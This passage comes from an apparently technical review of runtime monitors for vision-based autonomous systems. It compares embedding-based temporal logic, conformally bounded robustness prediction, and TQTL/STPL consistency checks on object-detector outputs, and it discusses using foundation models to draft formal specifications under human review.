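Part of the problem is the choice of predicate. "Released" means that the gripper is open now and held something earlier, but a single image cannot show what happened earlier. An engineer could instead use the predicate "open" and express the order of events in the formula F(holding ∧ F open). The approaching gripper is also open, so its resemblance to the later one would not cause an error.

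Rewriting the rule does not help when the important difference lies in a small part of the current image. A traffic light covers few pixels, so the embedding of a junction with a red light may be closer to that of the same junction with a green light than to that of another junction with a red light.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that ETL depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant concepts. They add that overlaps are rare in the tasks they tested and that conformal thresholds reduce missed detections. Reducing missed detections does not help with the open gripper, where recall was already perfect and the errors were false reports. Their suggestions for future work are more relevant, especially choosing or adapting the encoder to separate these concepts better. They also note that world models, which are trained to predict how a scene develops, can add information about the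 past that a single image lacks.

### Predicting physical margins instead

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) also lets engineers change the rules without retraining the network, but it keeps the physical quantities. The designer first fixes a list of simple temporal conditions about the recent past, such as "the distance to the pedestrian stayed above 2 metres for the last ten steps". A network then learns to predict the robustness of each condition from images. The monitor can evaluate any rule that joins these conditions with "and" and "or" using only minimums and maximums of the predictions.

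This structure carries error bounds on individual predictions over to the whole rule. Suppose the network predicts robustness values of 1.2 and 0.8 for two conditions, and each prediction is at most 0.5 too high. The true values are then at least 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule "both conditions hold" has a robustness of at least 0.3 and is satisfied. Conformal prediction supplies the 0.5 bound, and one calibration covers every rule the list can express. Hoxha and colleagues also prove that, for monitors of this kind, no smaller set of predictions would support all these rules.

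A second version predicts only the current quantities and assembles their history itself. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, it gave tighter bounds over short periods, while the first version's bounds were up to four times tighter over long periods. Both reached the guaranteed coverage on real driving data from Waymo.

Hoxha and colleagues criticise embedding temporal logic for having no certified coverage bounds. Kapoor and colleagues do prove one for a single predicate, but only Hoxha and colleagues' bound covers whole rules. However, Hoxha and colleagues' method needs training data that includes the true physical quantities, and it needs concepts that can be defined as numbers, which is easy for a distance but harder for "the gripper is holding the cup".

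### Objects that vanish without cause

Another kind of monitor checks whether a perception system's outputs are consistent with each other, so it needs no ground truth. Its input is the output of an object detector, which lists the class, confidence and bounding box of each object in each frame. STL is awkward for such lists because the number of objects keeps changing. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) can state requirements for every object in a frame and compare an object's attributes at different times. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which can also express requirements on the overlap and area of bounding boxes.

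Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give a simple TQTL rule: if the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must still report that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in the next five frames. They ran the detector SqueezeDet on KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and found a violation where the cyclist was missing from the detector's output in frames 84 and 85.

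Hekmatnejad and colleagues analyse six other KITTI frames, which cover a fifth of a second. Judging by the positions of the boxes, SqueezeDet classified one cyclist correctly in the first two frames, as a pedestrian in the third and correctly in the fourth. It missed the cyclist in the fifth and detected them again in the sixth. Such changes can be dangerous. The researchers cite the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, where sensors detected the pedestrian but the software did not settle on one class and so could not predict the person's path.

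One STPL rule requires that if the detector reports an object with high confidence, away from the edges of the image, and the object is gone in the next frame, another object must be hiding it. Applying this rule to KITTI's own labels, which normally serve as the correct answers, revealed inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of 21 sequences. A flagged label may still be correct, since an unlabeled wall or hedge could also hide a car.

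*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, by Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, used TQTL to compare SqueezeDet with another detector, YOLO. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, the checks found missed objects, wrong classes and objects that did not exist, without human labels. If an object is labeled a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next, at least one label must be wrong, but the check cannot determine which.

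### Consistent errors pass

The disappearance rule applies only to objects on the detector's list, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in three separate frames out of thirty violates it up to three times, but one that never finds the pedestrian doesn't violate it at all. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume, for most of their rules, that the detector always detects objects. A detector also passes if it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame or keeps reporting a nonexistent object in the same place. Violations therefore show that errors exist but put no upper limit on how many there are, and a detector that repeats the same error in every frame can have few violations.

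A second sensor can reveal some of these errors. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention the rule that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one laser measurement, which a persistent phantom would usually violate. Comparing the sensors would not reveal a pedestrian that both the camera and the laser miss.

Most of the rules also rely on a tracker to give each object a permanent number. In the fifth of the six KITTI frames, the cyclist's number belongs to a different person, so a check that follows the numbers reports a change of class. The actual errors are a missed cyclist and mixed-up identities. Checking whether boxes overlap, instead of whether numbers match, avoids this dependence but makes the formulas more complicated.

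In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built a tool that runs such checks while a car is driving. With ten objects in view, it took about half a millisecond per frame. They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA on scenarios that often cause perception failures, such as a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crossing the road, but report only computing times, not how often the tool detected failures or raised false alarms.

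The rule for consistent detections requires every object detected with high confidence, away from the edges of the image, to have been present in the previous frame. It therefore flags objects that appear suddenly, which might include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, but it never flags an object that disappears permanently.

### Who writes the rules

The second PerceMon rule has a subtler problem, because its printed formula is weaker than its description. The description requires each object's box to overlap by at least 30% with the same object's box in the previous frame. The formula requires only that the previous frame contain some object for which "if it is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. Any other object makes this true automatically, because the "if" part is false. A car could therefore jump across the image without violating the formula, as long as the previous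 frame contained a second car. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix the formula.

If specialists can make such mistakes, engineers without training in logic will need help. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, to draft the specifications. A model would read regulations, accident reports and engineering documents and suggest formal rules. Software would then check that each rule is well formed, uses its symbols consistently and can be satisfied, and would compare it with the system's recorded behaviour. Rules that fail would go back to the model for another attempt, and people would review the results. Each rule would link to the sentence it came from so that reviewers can compare the two.

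Zheng and colleagues warn that a draft can be valid logic and still misrepresent the requirement, for example by leaving out an exception. The PerceMon formula shows how this can happen. It is well formed and satisfiable, and ordinary recordings would rarely violate it, so it could pass all of the automatic checks. A test recording in which one car jumps while another stays in place would reveal the error. Reviewers may therefore need examples of what a rule accepts and rejects more than the formula itself.

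Zheng and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they describe earlier systems that cover parts of the process. TARGET translates traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks the result and turns it into scenarios for testing automated driving. SAFE does something similar with accident reports. Both produce tests for use before deployment. Zheng and colleagues recommend the same cycle of drafting and checking for monitors that run in the vehicle, but they cite no trial in which a model drafted one. The complete process, from regulation to reviewed rule to running monitor, is still a research plan.

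Human review would be harder for rules over embeddings than for rules over physical quantities. A reviewer can judge whether 30 km/h is a sensible limit, but not whether 0.409 is a sensible embedding distance from a photograph of an empty gripper. The reviewer would have to look at images on both sides of the threshold and decide whether the threshold separates them correctly.
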